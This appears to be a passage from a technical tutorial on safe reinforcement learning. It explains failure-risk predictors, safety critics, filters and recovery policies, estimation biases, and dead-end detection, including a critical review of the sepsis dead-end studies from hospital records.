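estimated Q_F(s,a) = Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V̂_F(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

Here P̂ is the model's probability for each next state and V̂_F is the predicted risk of that state. The controller calculates this for every available action and takes the action with the lowest result.

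Suppose that in A braking leads to a state with a risk of 0.1 and swerving to one with a risk of 0.7. A perfect model gives exactly these values, and the controller brakes. Now suppose the model confuses the two outcomes, so that for each action it puts a probability e on the wrong next state. The estimates become

braking: 0.1(1 − e) + 0.7e = 0.1 + 0.6e

swerving: 0.7(1 − e) + 0.1e = 0.7 − 0.6e.

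At e = 0.2, the estimates are 0.22 for braking and 0.58 for swerving. Both are wrong, but braking still has the lower estimate. Both estimates are 0.4 at e = 0.5, and the ranking reverses when e is above 0.5. At e = 0.6, for example, the estimates are 0.46 for braking and 0.34 for swerving, so the controller swerves.

Other errors can make the controller choose wrongly well before e reaches 0.5. At e = 0.4, the estimates are 0.34 for braking and 0.46 for swerving, a gap of 0.12. If the predictor also overestimates the risk of braking by 0.07 and underestimates the risk of swerving by 0.07, the controller picks swerving.

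Look-ahead can separate A from B because the model predicts what braking and swerving do in each situation, which the state risk does not capture. The model can be trained on records without failures, as long as they include actions and the states that followed. The state predictor needs outcomes but no record of the actions, so it can be trained on different data. However, it must be accurate even in states that the old policy rarely reached, because a new action may lead there.

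Looking further ahead means comparing more action sequences, and every step adds some error from the model. With two actions, there are 32 possible sequences of five steps. Robots with many possible movements usually compare only a limited number of candidates. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one system, τ₀-WM, that generates possible futures and scores them by their predicted progress on the task.

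Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, tested the idea with a simulator in place of a learned model. They used π0.5, the same type of VLA as in FastHarness. π0.5 had learned to imitate robot actions, not to predict success. Without changing the VLA, they fitted a linear predictor, called a probe, to its internal activations from 1,400 successful and failed attempts. The probe's target was 0 throughout a failed attempt and rose towards 1 as a successful attempt neared its end.

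A probe could score well on such data by tracking how much time had passed. To rule this out, the researchers compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step. The probe ranked about 92% of the pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

They then used the probe to help choose actions. At each decision, the VLA generated 16 action sequences, and the program tried the first five actions of each in the simulator from the same starting point. If any sequences completed the task, the program chose the one with the highest probe score among them. Otherwise, it put the probe score and the simulator's own reward on a common scale, added them, and chose the sequence with the highest total. The table gives the success rates on three tasks that the VLA usually failed.

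| Task | VLA's usual choice | Random candidate | Selected candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Wine rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

On the plate task, choosing a candidate at random accounted for 7 of the nearly 18 percentage points gained. The selector added the rest, but it used the simulator's reward and success check as well as the probe, so the experiment doesn't show how much the probe contributed. On the drawer task, the differences could have been due to chance.

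The method took about twice as long as random selection and more than twenty times as long as the VLA's usual choice. Each additional success over random selection required about 39 minutes of computing on the plate task and 185 on the drawer task. A real robot also cannot try sixteen actions and return to the same starting point each time. It would need either a learned model, which would introduce errors, or a learned action-value function that ranks the candidates without simulating them. Zhang and colleagues therefore present the selector as a diagnostic tool rather than a practical controller.

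On RobotWin, another set of simulated tasks, probes predicted outcomes well for tasks they had trained on, but for new tasks they did worse than always guessing the average outcome.

### Giving the prediction to a learned policy

A policy can take the predicted risk as an input, alongside others such as position and speed. Training on rewards then determines the response, so nobody has to choose it in advance. The response can also differ between states with the same predicted risk if the other inputs distinguish them.

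The second program in Frost Hollow worked this way. The right response to the same warning could be a step left, a step right or no step, depending on where the player stood. The program learned which to choose by estimating a value for each action. The prediction made the problem solvable, but the program still had to learn the effects of its actions.

Graves, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Learning predictive representations in autonomous driving to improve deep reinforcement learning*, used predictions to drive a simulated racing car and a small real robot. A network predicted, over several timescales, how far the vehicle would be from the centre of the lane and at what angle to the road if it kept doing roughly what it had just done. The policy chose the steering and speed from these predictions, the current speed and the last action, rather than directly from the camera images.

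The researchers report faster learning, smoother driving and better performance on unfamiliar roads, including some with damaged lane markings. But only three of the six test tracks in the simulator were completed by any learned policy. The predictions were also of lane position rather than failure, so the results support the general approach more than any particular use of a crash alarm.

They use a thought experiment to explain why the predictions should not assume good driving. A perfect driver always stays in the centre of the lane, so every deviation predicted under that driver's policy is zero, even just before a sharp bend. These predictions therefore give the control policy no information about the bend. A prediction of what happens if the car keeps going straight does reveal the bend.

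### When the response changes the training data

Something similar can happen by accident when an alarm works. The crashes it prevents never appear in the records that its designers later use to retrain it. The states where it helped then look safe, and the retrained alarm may no longer go off in them.

Suppose a driver brakes when the displayed risk is 0.4 or more and otherwise flips a coin to decide whether to brake. After each round, the designers retrain the predictor using only that round's data.

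| Round | Display in A | Actual risk in A | Display in B | Actual risk in B | Average actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 (brakes) | 0.4 | 0.7 (brakes) | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 (flips a coin) | 0.7 | 0.7 (brakes) | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 (brakes) | 0.7 | 0.7 (brakes) | 0.40 |

After the first round, the alarm stops sounding in A, where braking works, but continues in B, where braking causes crashes. The crashes in A then return, the next retraining restores the alarm there, and the cycle repeats. Across the two situations combined, the driver never does better than without an alarm and does worse in every second round, even though the predictor correctly learns the risk under the driver's latest behaviour each time.

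The problem does not arise in Frost Hollow, because the program predicts the wind, which the player cannot affect. If it predicted lost heat instead, every successful escape would lower the prediction. A car could similarly predict ice or an approaching lorry, but the designer would still have to work out how dangerous each is for the driver.

FastHarness has partial safeguards of this kind. It reviews a stage of a task less often as successes accumulate, but it does not count corrective actions among them. It keeps a record of past errors and reviews similar situations even after the stage's overall success rate has improved. It also continues to make random checks.

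Graves and colleagues instead keep predicting the risk under the old policy while learning from the new data. They weight each recorded action by its probability under the old policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy, which is the one that generated the data. Suppose the driver now brakes in A nine times out of ten. In 100 visits, there are on average 9 crashes after braking and 7 after swerving, so the raw risk is 0.16. The estimate for a coin-flipping driver weights each braking outcome by 0.5/0.9 and each swerving outcome by 0.5/0.1. The weighted total is 5 + 35 = 40 crashes per 100 visits, which gives the original risk of 0.4.

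The probabilities in the divisor are usually unknown for human drivers. Graves and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish recorded actions from random ones.

If the driver always brakes in A, the new data contain no swerves, so no weighting can help. To collect some, the driver would have to keep swerving there occasionally, and swerving one time in ten raises the crash risk in A from 0.1 to 0.16.

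## Learning the risk of each action

A controller can also learn Q_F(s,a) directly from experience, without a dynamics model. The network that estimates it, called a safety critic, takes a state and an action and returns one number. A critic that has learned the driver's table outputs 0.1 for braking in A and 0.7 for swerving, so the controller only has to compare them. Unlike a predictor of state risk, the critic needs training data that records the action at each step.

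### The update

The training rule follows from the two equations that connect state risk and action risk. Together they give

Q_F(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) Σ π(a′|s′) Q_F(s′,a′),

summed over the next states s′ and the next actions a′. The inner sum becomes 1 if s′ is a failure and 0 if the episode ends harmlessly there.

The program doesn't know P, but every recorded step is a sample from it. After each step, the program therefore moves its estimate a little way towards a target:

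Q_F(s,a) ← Q_F(s,a) + α [target − Q_F(s,a)].

The target is 1 if the next state is a failure, 0 if the episode ended harmlessly, and γ Q_F(s′,a′) otherwise, where γ is the discount factor and a′ is the policy's action in s′.

Suppose the driver comes to a junction where the fast road leads to situation A and the slow road has a crash risk of 0.2. The fast road's estimated crash risk is currently 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and we ignore the discount for now. If the driver takes the fast road and brakes in A, the target is 0.1 and the estimate falls to 0.46. If the driver swerves in A, the target is 0.7 and the estimate rises to 0.52. When the driver flips a coin to choose between braking and swerving, the targets average 0.4 over many trips, and the estimate settles around that value.

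When the critic is a neural network, the program trains it to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the targets over a batch of recorded steps. The program usually computes the targets with a target network, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, because otherwise each correction to the estimate could also shift the target.

### Which later actions the score assumes

This rule is called SARSA, after the state, action, reward, next state and next action it uses. Expected SARSA averages over all the actions the policy might take next instead of using just one. Both estimate the risk of an action, assuming the driver follows the policy afterwards.

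Q-learning instead assumes that the agent takes the best action at every later step, so its target for risk is γ times the lowest Q_F(s′,a′) over all actions a′. Daley and colleagues note that Q-learning is Expected Sarsa for a policy that always picks the best-scoring action.

The difference can change which road is chosen. Q-learning gives the fast road a risk of 0.1, which is the risk if the driver brakes on reaching A. SARSA gives it 0.4, the risk if the driver flips a coin there. If the slow road has a risk of 0.2, Q-learning favours the fast road and SARSA favours the slow one. The fast road is safer for a driver who will brake in A, but not for one who will flip a coin.

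This matters for a system that also pursues a reward. If the policy takes risks to save time, a Q-learning critic underestimates the danger, because its score assumes careful driving from the next step on. A SARSA critic trained on the policy's early, clumsy attempts overestimates the risk of sensible actions, because bad ones used to follow them.

### What the discount does to the score

With γ at 0.9, an action that is certain to lead to failure ten steps later scores 0.9⁹, or 0.39. The last step before the failure has a target of 1, and each of the nine steps before it multiplies the score by 0.9. *Learning to be Safe* assigns the 1 to the failure state itself, so the score is multiplied by 0.9 once more, which gives the 0.35 mentioned earlier.

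Discounting can reverse the ranking of actions by risk. An action with a 50% chance of an immediate crash scores 0.5, so a controller that picks the lowest score would instead choose the certain but later crash, which scores 0.39. Discounting also shortens a filter's warning time, as it did the alarm's. With the default settings in *Learning to be Safe*, a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, the filter allows an action that makes failure certain seven or more steps later.

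Raising the discount also has a drawback. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) plotted their critic's scores around obstacles at several discounts. Higher discounts gave earlier warning, but at the highest discount, the raised scores spread so far that the critic barely distinguished safe positions from unsafe ones.

### Three ways to use the critic

The simplest controller takes the action with the lowest score. This suits a system whose only aim is to avoid failure, but a robot that follows the rule may never do its job.

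A filter lets a policy that pursues the task choose actions, and rejects only those that score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, a filter on the coin-flipping driver rejects swerving in A and braking in B. It accepts both actions in E and rejects both in C and D, where it needs a fallback, such as taking the lowest-scoring action. With that fallback, the crash rate is 32%, compared with 30% for always taking the safest action, because the driver can still swerve in E.

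The critic can also change what the policy learns. The program subtracts a penalty λ·Q_F(s,a) from the reward, raising λ when the average risk is above a set limit and lowering it when the risk is below that limit. Suppose swerving earns 1 point because it keeps the car moving, and braking earns nothing. In A, braking scores higher once λ exceeds 1.67 (1 divided by the risk difference of 0.6). In E, where the difference is 0.2, λ has to exceed 5. At λ = 3, the driver brakes in A and swerves everywhere else, with a crash rate of 34%.

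The limit applies to the average over many states, so a policy can meet it while taking a large risk in a rare state. Some systems therefore combine the penalty with a filter.

### Filters in practice

SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), the method in *Learning to be Safe*, was one such combination. It trained in two phases. In the first, the robot practised an easier task where failures were acceptable, for instance in a simulator, while the program trained the policy and the critic together. The policy tended to choose actions that scored just under the threshold, because those gave the critic the most information about where the boundary lay.

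In the second phase, the robot learned a harder task. At each step, the program drew several actions from the policy, discarded those that scored above the threshold, and chose among the rest according to the policy's probabilities. If none passed, it took the action with the lowest score. A λ penalty also discouraged the policy from proposing actions that the filter would reject.

In theory, the critic estimates the risk of taking an action when the filter screens all later actions, so the estimate doesn't count dangerous later actions that the filter would have blocked. In practice, the researchers computed the critic's targets with unfiltered actions, because early in training the critic rated nearly every action as dangerous and the filter then blocked most of the useful ones.

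They tested SQRL on three simulated tasks, with several other safe-learning methods and a standard learner, soft actor-critic (SAC), for comparison:

- A point with noisy movements had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by going the long way round. SQRL fell in about 1% of the time while it learned the task.
- A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second had to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with SAC.
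- A five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than it had in practice. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but SAC performed the task better.

On the bridge task, the threshold controlled how much risk the policy took. At 0.05 the point went around the pits, and at 0.2 it crossed between them. The failure counts exclude the practice phase, which lasted half a million steps for the four-legged robot and a million for the hand. They are therefore evidence for SQRL where failures during practice do little harm, which is the case it was designed for.

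*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* dropped the separate practice phase and instead trained the critic to overestimate risk. The program collected episodes with a filtered policy, updated the critic, the policy and λ, then repeated the cycle. It also kept each new policy close to the previous one, so that a single update could not lead the robot into situations that were rare in the critic's training data.

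The filter's threshold depended on recent results:

threshold = (1 − γ)(allowed failure rate − failure rate in the last round).

With γ at 0.99, an allowed rate of 3% and a recent rate of 2%, the threshold is 0.0001. If the recent rate is 4%, the threshold is negative, so no probability can satisfy it. In practice, the program sampled up to 100 actions and took the one with the lowest score, whether or not it met the threshold.

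The five simulated tasks were steering a point and a car past traps, pushing a block without toppling it, pushing a block without leaving a marked area, and walking on four legs. The comparison methods included ordinary reinforcement learning with and without a penalty of 10 for each failure, constrained policy optimization (which limits expected failures during policy updates), and a filter based on 20 critics. The conservative critic cut failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. Constrained policy optimization and the 20 critics also got close to zero failures eventually, but took longer.

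Each result averaged only four runs. Failures occurred even when the researchers set the allowed rate to zero, mostly early in training. This is expected, since a critic that starts with no data can predict failures only after training on some.

### Switching to a recovery policy

SQRL and the conservative critic could choose only among actions the task policy proposed. If the policy had never learned to brake, the filter could reject every swerve and still have no better action to choose. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore trained a separate recovery policy only to minimize the critic's score.

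Their system began with recorded examples of failures, such as a robot driven towards the nearest obstacle, and trained the critic and the recovery policy on them. After that, each step went as follows:

1. The task policy proposed an action.
2. The critic scored it.
3. If the score was at or below the threshold, the robot carried out the action. Otherwise the recovery policy chose a different one.
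4. The program updated the critic and both policies from the result.

The task policy's training record stored the action the policy proposed, even when the recovery policy overrode it. Suppose the driver proposes swerving in A and the recovery policy brakes. The program stores the outcome under "swerve". The task policy then learns that proposing a swerve in A gets the car stopped, and it can look for a proposal that makes more progress. Without this relabelling, the system rarely completed a block-lifting task. The critic's record kept the action the robot actually carried out.

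The researchers tried two kinds of recovery policy. One was a network that output an action directly. The other used a learned dynamics model to predict where short sequences of actions would lead, and favored sequences whose states and actions had low critic scores.

The simulated tasks were three kinds of two-dimensional navigation, a maze seen through camera images, and two versions of lifting one block from a group without toppling the others. The score was the number of successes divided by the number of failures, with 1 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. On a real surgical research robot, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it scored about three times as high, though with only three runs per method.

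SQRL and all but two of the other rival methods used the same pretrained critic, so the experiments mostly compared ways of using a critic rather than different critics. The researchers tuned the critic's discount and threshold for Recovery RL and then used the same values for the other methods, which may have favoured their own system. On the block tasks, the network that output actions directly did much worse than planning with a model, perhaps because it could not compensate for errors in the critic.

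In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a failure happened. The critic had scored the danger correctly, but the recovery policy's action did not prevent the failure. Either the robot had no safe action left, or the recovery policy failed to find one. The researchers suggest calling a human in such cases, which would help only if a safe action remained.

They also considered predicting the risk of states instead of actions. This would have been simpler but could have started a recovery only after the robot had reached a dangerous state, whereas a critic that estimates the risk of each action can reject the step that leads there.

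### Choosing the lowest estimate favours errors

A critic's errors do more damage when a controller searches for the action with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose ten actions all have a true risk of 0.3, and the critic's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the ten estimates has a mean of about 0.15, half the true risk. This happens because the controller tends to pick the action whose risk the critic underestimates most.

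Choosing among the actions does no harm in this example, because they are all equally dangerous. But a filter can easily do harm. With a threshold of 0.2, it should reject all ten actions, yet it lets at least one through 82% of the time. With a hundred candidates, as in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, the lowest estimate would average 0.05. Errors for similar actions are usually correlated, so the real effect is probably smaller, but more candidates still mean more chances for a misleading estimate.

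Q-learning spreads the underestimation to earlier states, because it uses the lowest estimate in one state as the target for the actions that lead there. An action that leads to the state with ten equal choices would get a target of 0.15γ instead of 0.3γ. If that action competes with other underestimated actions, the target one step earlier is even lower. SARSA doesn't take the minimum in its target, but the underestimation returns if the policy picks actions for their low estimates.

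### Actions missing from the data

If the driver has always swerved in B, the data don't show what happens when it brakes there. A table of risk scores that starts at zero would still have zero for braking, so a controller that picks the action with the lowest score would brake, even though the true risk is 0.7. A neural network would estimate the risk from similar situations, perhaps from A, where braking is safe. Its estimate may be right or badly wrong, and nothing in the training data would correct it.

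A system that learns online corrects such a mistake by trying the action and sometimes crashing, but a system that learns from a fixed dataset never gets that correction. It also uses the wrong score as a target for earlier steps, so the error spreads to actions that are in the data.

The usual training statistics don't reveal this. They measure the Bellman error, the gap between an estimate and its average target, and a small gap seems to indicate a good critic. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that it need not. On any step that doesn't end the episode,

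Bellman error = error in this estimate − γ × average error in the next estimate.

Errors in the same direction therefore largely cancel. If every score is 0.2 too low and γ is 0.99, the Bellman error is 0.002 in size on every step before the last. On the last step, where the target is the real outcome, it is the full 0.2. The average size over an episode of 500 steps is about 0.0024.

When the data come from the policy itself and the average Bellman error is b, the average error in the estimates can be anywhere from b/(1 + γ) to b/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a Bellman error of 0.002 could mean an estimation error anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.2.

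Gaps in the data make this problem worse. Suppose the data show that the fast road leads to A but include nothing that happened in A. The critic could score A's next action 0.8 and the fast road 0.8γ, or score them 0.01 and 0.01γ. Both pairs have zero Bellman error on the recorded step, and so does every other pair in that ratio.

Fujimoto and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice by estimating the returns of trained policies on five simulated robots. One method adjusted both the estimate and its target to bring the Bellman error down. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, held the target still while it adjusted the estimate. On data from a slightly randomised version of the policy for a humanoid robot, the results were:

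| Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Error in the estimates, relative to the average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts estimate and target | 0.53 | 69% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 138 | 3% |

The method with the far smaller Bellman error produced much less accurate estimates. Both methods estimated the value of rewards rather than the probability of failure, but the equations are the same. The result also supports the use of target networks in SQRL and Recovery RL, since they keep the target from moving with the estimate. The accuracy of fitted Q-evaluation still depended on the data. Its errors ranged from 10% to 30% across the five robots when a much more random policy collected the data.

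For one method on data from the policy itself, the Bellman error tracked accuracy fairly well, so it can help monitor a single training run. Checking whether the scores are right still requires a calibration test, which covers only the actions that were taken.

### Pessimistic estimates and ensembles

One way to counter misleadingly low scores is to train two critics and use the higher of their estimates, as Recovery RL did. In the example with ten equal actions, if the two critics' errors are independent, this raises the average lowest estimate from 0.15 to about 0.23. The true value is 0.3, so this removes about half of the bias.

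*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* builds the caution into training. Besides the usual squared error, the program minimises

α × (average score of actions in the data − average score of the current policy's actions),

where α now sets the strength of the caution. This pushes up the scores of actions that the policy favours and pulls down those that are common in the data. If the critic could set each score separately, it would settle at

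score = target + α (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1),

where β(a|s) is the share of action a in the data for that state.

Suppose 80% of the records for A show braking and 20% show swerving, the policy now chooses each with probability 0.5, and α is 0.1. The score for braking becomes 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.5/0.8 − 1), or about 0.06. The score for swerving becomes 0.7 + 0.1 × (0.5/0.2 − 1), or 0.85. Braking now scores slightly too low, so the overestimate holds on average over the policy's actions but not for each one. If the policy favours an action that is missing from the data, no target holds that action's score down, so the score keeps rising and the filter tends to reject the action.

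This is a sensible default for a filter, but the critic cannot distinguish dangerous actions from merely new ones. If swerving is the only escape in B and the data contain hardly any swerves, a pessimistic critic discourages the driver from swerving.

An ensemble is a group of critics that start from different random settings. They should agree where data are plentiful but often disagree where data are scarce, so a controller can act more cautiously when they disagree. The 20-critic filter in the comparison above used this approach and reduced failures, but more slowly than the single conservative critic. Critics that learn from the same incomplete records can also agree on a wrong answer.

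### Learning state values as well

Noisy targets also cause errors, and learning V_F alongside Q_F can reduce the experience needed to correct them. QV-learning, one such method, uses γV_F(s′) as the target for Q_F(s,a) and trains V_F by ordinary bootstrapping. With 18 possible actions, Expected Sarsa needs 18 reasonable estimates for the next state before their average is reliable. QV-learning needs only one estimate, which improves with every visit to the state, whichever action the driver takes. This explains the faster early learning that Daley and colleagues found with many actions and a fixed policy.

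The advantage disappeared when the goal was to learn the best policy. QVMAX, the standard version for that purpose, updates the state value from the outcome of whatever action the driver took, and assumes good choices only from the next state on. For the coin-flipping driver, it would learn a risk of 0.4 for state A, although the best action there has a risk of 0.1, so any action that leads to A would look too dangerous. In a test with four states, QVMAX's errors levelled off well above zero. A corrected version sets the state value from the best action score, which removed the bias but made the method little more than Q-learning with a delay.

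AV-learning clearly beat Q-learning in the small test. It represents each action value as a state value plus an advantage and trains both parts on the same error. In the simplest version, a crash after braking in A raises the state value and braking's advantage by equal amounts. Swerving shares the state value, so its score also rises, by half as much as braking's. One experience therefore updates every action in A.

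With neural networks, the gain from splitting values this way depended on the implementation. The dueling network of Wang and colleagues, which uses this split, was not consistently better than an ordinary action-value network on five simplified Atari games. A new version, Regularized Dueling Q-learning, keeps both parts small by penalizing their squares. It significantly outperformed the other two in all five games, with 30 runs each. None of these tests involved a safety critic, so any benefit for predicting failure is an extrapolation.

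Sharing between actions also does not replace missing data. Suppose a driver always brakes in A, and the state part and action parts of the risk estimate all start at zero. The simplest version of AV-learning correctly learns a risk of 0.1 for braking, with 0.05 in the state part and 0.05 in braking's own part. Swerving has a true risk of 0.7, but its estimate includes only the state part, 0.05, so the controller would swerve.

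## States where no action helps, and actions to avoid

Learning the risk of each action helps only if some action is safer than the others. In some states, all actions are equally risky, so the controller can protect itself only by avoiding those states. A method that recognises such states can also flag the actions that lead to them.

### Dead ends and rescue states

A dead end is a state from which failure follows with probability 1, whatever the controller does. The failure may come many steps later, and every state on the way is also a dead end. A car that can no longer stop before it hits a pedestrian is in a dead end. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) studied dead ends because they waste training time. A program that explores at random can keep trying actions in a dead end for many steps, even though none of them can prevent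 the failure.

A dead end is a state where even the best possible policy has a risk of 1. A state risk of 1 under one policy does not prove that the state is a dead end, because another policy might avoid the failure. Suppose that in some state swerving always causes a crash and braking never does. A driver who always swerves has a state risk of 1 there, but could escape by braking. Situation D is not quite a dead end either, since the driver escapes one time in ten.

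Recovery RL can mistake a safe state for a dead end, because its critic estimates risk under the task policy, which may not yet have learned to handle that state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) instead measures risk under a separate policy trained only to avoid failure.

A rescue state is one from which a good outcome is certain if the controller chooses well. At every step, at least one action leads to the good outcome or to another rescue state. Unlike a dead end, which no action leads out of, a rescue state can be lost through a wrong action. Situation E is a rescue state because braking carries no risk, although swerving leads to a crash one time in five. Situations A, B, C and D are neither rescue states nor dead ends.

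### Two value functions

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, look for dead ends in hospital records with two value functions. Both use Q-learning without a discount:

- The first gives a reward of −1 when an episode ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The value of an action is then −Q_F*(s,a), where Q_F*(s,a) is the action risk if the controller makes the safest choice at every later step.
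- The second gives +1 when an episode ends well and 0 otherwise. The value of an action is the highest achievable probability of a good ending.

If every episode ends in either failure or success, the second value is simply 1 − Q_F*(s,a), so in theory it adds no information. In practice, two neural networks estimate the values separately and make different errors. The method raises a flag only when both networks give a bad score.

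The state value can be used to detect a dead end because it is based on the best action. If the lowest Q_F* in a state is 1, every action leads to certain failure. If it is below 1, escape is possible, but the action values are needed to identify which action allows it. They matter most just before a dead end, where one action may lead into it and another may still avoid it.

### A cap on the probability of each action

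Fatemi and colleagues then set a requirement called treatment security. If an action leads to a dead end or straight to failure with probability at least λ, the policy should take it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, if an action has an 80% chance of leading to one of these outcomes, the policy should choose it at most 20% of the time.

Nobody can check this directly without knowing which states are dead ends. The first value function gets around the problem, because

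Q_F*(s,a) = P + F + M.

Here P is the probability that the next state is a dead end, and F is the probability that it is a failure. M is the probability that it is neither, but that failure comes later despite the best choices. Since M cannot be negative, Q_F* is at least P + F. A policy that satisfies

π(a|s) ≤ 1 − Q_F*(s,a)

therefore takes the action with probability at most 1 − (P + F), which meets the requirement for every λ.

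The requirement is a design choice, and it doesn't minimise failures. In A, the cap is 0.9 for braking and 0.3 for swerving, so the driver has to brake 70% to 90% of the time, which gives a crash risk between 0.16 and 0.28. Always braking would lower the risk to 0.1, but the cap doesn't allow it. The rule was originally meant for a program that must keep trying different actions, and it makes more sense there than for a driver who already knows the risks.

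In D, both caps are 0.1. The probabilities of the two actions must add up to 1, but the caps allow a total of only 0.2, so no policy can obey both caps. The theorem applies only to policies that obey the caps, so it is vacuously true in D.

*Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a patent application for the earlier method, turns the caps into a policy by dividing each cap by the sum of all the caps. In A, this gives braking a probability of 0.75 and swerving 0.25, both within their caps. If every action is certain to lead to failure, the policy gives them all equal probability. The application describes the resulting policy as always secure, but in D the policy gives each action a probability of 0.5, five times its cap.

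The numbers can still help a decision-maker in D. Neither action is preferable to the other, so any remaining effort should go into limiting the damage from a crash. The numbers can also help the driver avoid D in the first place. A road that always leads to D has a risk of 0.9 and a cap of 0.1, so the driver should take another road if there is one. If the two risks in D were instead 0.9 and 0.6, the caps would still conflict, but the second action would clearly be better, so the driver should compare the risks and ignore the caps.

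A state can be unsafe even when its caps don't conflict. If D offered ten actions, each with a risk of 0.9, the caps would add up to exactly 1. Choosing among the ten with equal probability would satisfy the rule, but the driver would still crash nine times in ten.

### The sepsis study

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors in intensive care often treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The records came from MIMIC-III, a database of patients at one Boston hospital, and covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps, each with 44 measurements. They sorted the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, giving 25 possible treatments. One network summarised the patient's history, including past treatment, as a state,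 and two more estimated the value functions.

The researchers gave a treatment a red flag if the first network scored it at −0.25 or below and the second at 0.75 or below. Such scores meant that the estimated risk of death was at least 25% even with the best care afterwards. They flagged a state by applying the same thresholds to the median score of all 25 treatments. They didn't use the best score because it was the most likely to contain a large error.

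The table gives the share of red flags among the test patients, who were 15% of the total. Time is measured back from the end of each patient's record.

| Time before the end | Treatments flagged, non-survivors | Treatments flagged, survivors | States flagged, non-survivors | States flagged, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 hours | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
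| 8 hours | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 hours | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

The flags are much more common among patients who died than among survivors, but they still miss most of the deaths. If the 24-hour rates applied to all 282 non-survivors and 2,660 survivors in the test group, the flags would identify about 34 patients who died and 16 who lived. These rates may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers chose the thresholds using histograms that show test patients.

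A red flag is also much weaker evidence than the term "dead end" suggests. An estimated 25% risk of death is far from certainty, and some treatment might still work even when the median score is bad. The 25% is also not a calibrated probability, because the researchers added extra deaths to every batch of training data. They warn doctors not to read the flags as exact dead ends.

The paper concludes that 12% of the treatments reduced the patients' chances of survival. The flags alone don't show this, because the threshold applies to the total risk and not to the reducible risk, the amount that a better choice would remove. It would flag both actions in D, although neither is worse than the other. Many of the flagged treatments may also have been no worse than the alternatives, since nearly as many non-survivors were in flagged states, where the typical treatment also scored badly, as received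 flagged treatments.

As further evidence, the researchers compared the treatments patients received with the five best-scoring ones and found a large gap. But picking the best of 25 estimates favours treatments whose scores are too high by mistake, especially treatments that are rare in the data. Twenty of the 25 treatments include a vasopressor, but only 29% of the patients ever received one. The researchers acknowledge that their networks probably extrapolated, and they did not use existing methods to limit this.

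The claim of an early warning rests on 151 patients whose records covered at least 24 hours before their first flag and 16 hours after it. On average, the estimated values started to fall 4 to 8 hours before the flag, which is one or two steps of data. The paper's figures show that fluids and vasopressors increased sharply at the same time, so the doctors had apparently already noticed the deterioration. The introduction nevertheless describes the fall as coming 4 to 8 hours before the doctors' interventions. Since past treatment is part of the state, the networks' estimates may even have fallen because of the doctors' reaction.

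*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) presents a later version of the method that estimates the whole distribution of outcomes for each treatment and judges the treatment by the average of the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. It also adds a penalty that makes the estimates more pessimistic. On 6,188 patients from a newer version of the database, its warnings came about 10 hours earlier on average than those of the 2021 method. It scored 0.79 at separating non-survivors from survivors, compared with 0.66 for the 2021 method, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

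Either change alone produced most of this improvement. The old method scored 0.77 with only the penalty added and the same with only the distribution. The second result is surprising because, when every episode ends in −1 or 0, the true average of the worst tenth is −10 times the probability of death, down to a minimum of −1, so it adds no information beyond that probability. The gain therefore probably comes from how the networks learn rather than from the new measure of risk.

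### Sicker patients receive stronger treatment

In both studies, the models learned from records of doctors' treatment choices, and doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients. If the records don't fully capture how sick a patient is, the treatment appears to cause harm that comes from the illness, a problem called confounding by severity.

Suppose the driver's record doesn't distinguish D from E. The driver sees the danger and brakes in 90 of 100 visits to D, but in only 10 of 100 visits to E. The 100 cases of braking then include 81 crashes, all in D, and the 100 cases of swerving include 27 crashes, 9 in D and 18 in E. Braking looks three times as dangerous as swerving, although it makes no difference in D and is safer in E. A critic trained on these records would rate braking as worse, and more records of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

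The 44 measurements in the sepsis study account for some of the differences in how ill the patients were. But reinforcement learning on such records assumes that they include everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* says this is rarely true, because doctors often don't record their overall impression of a patient. It recommends treating the outputs as hypotheses. Killian and colleagues likewise make no causal claims about the treatments.

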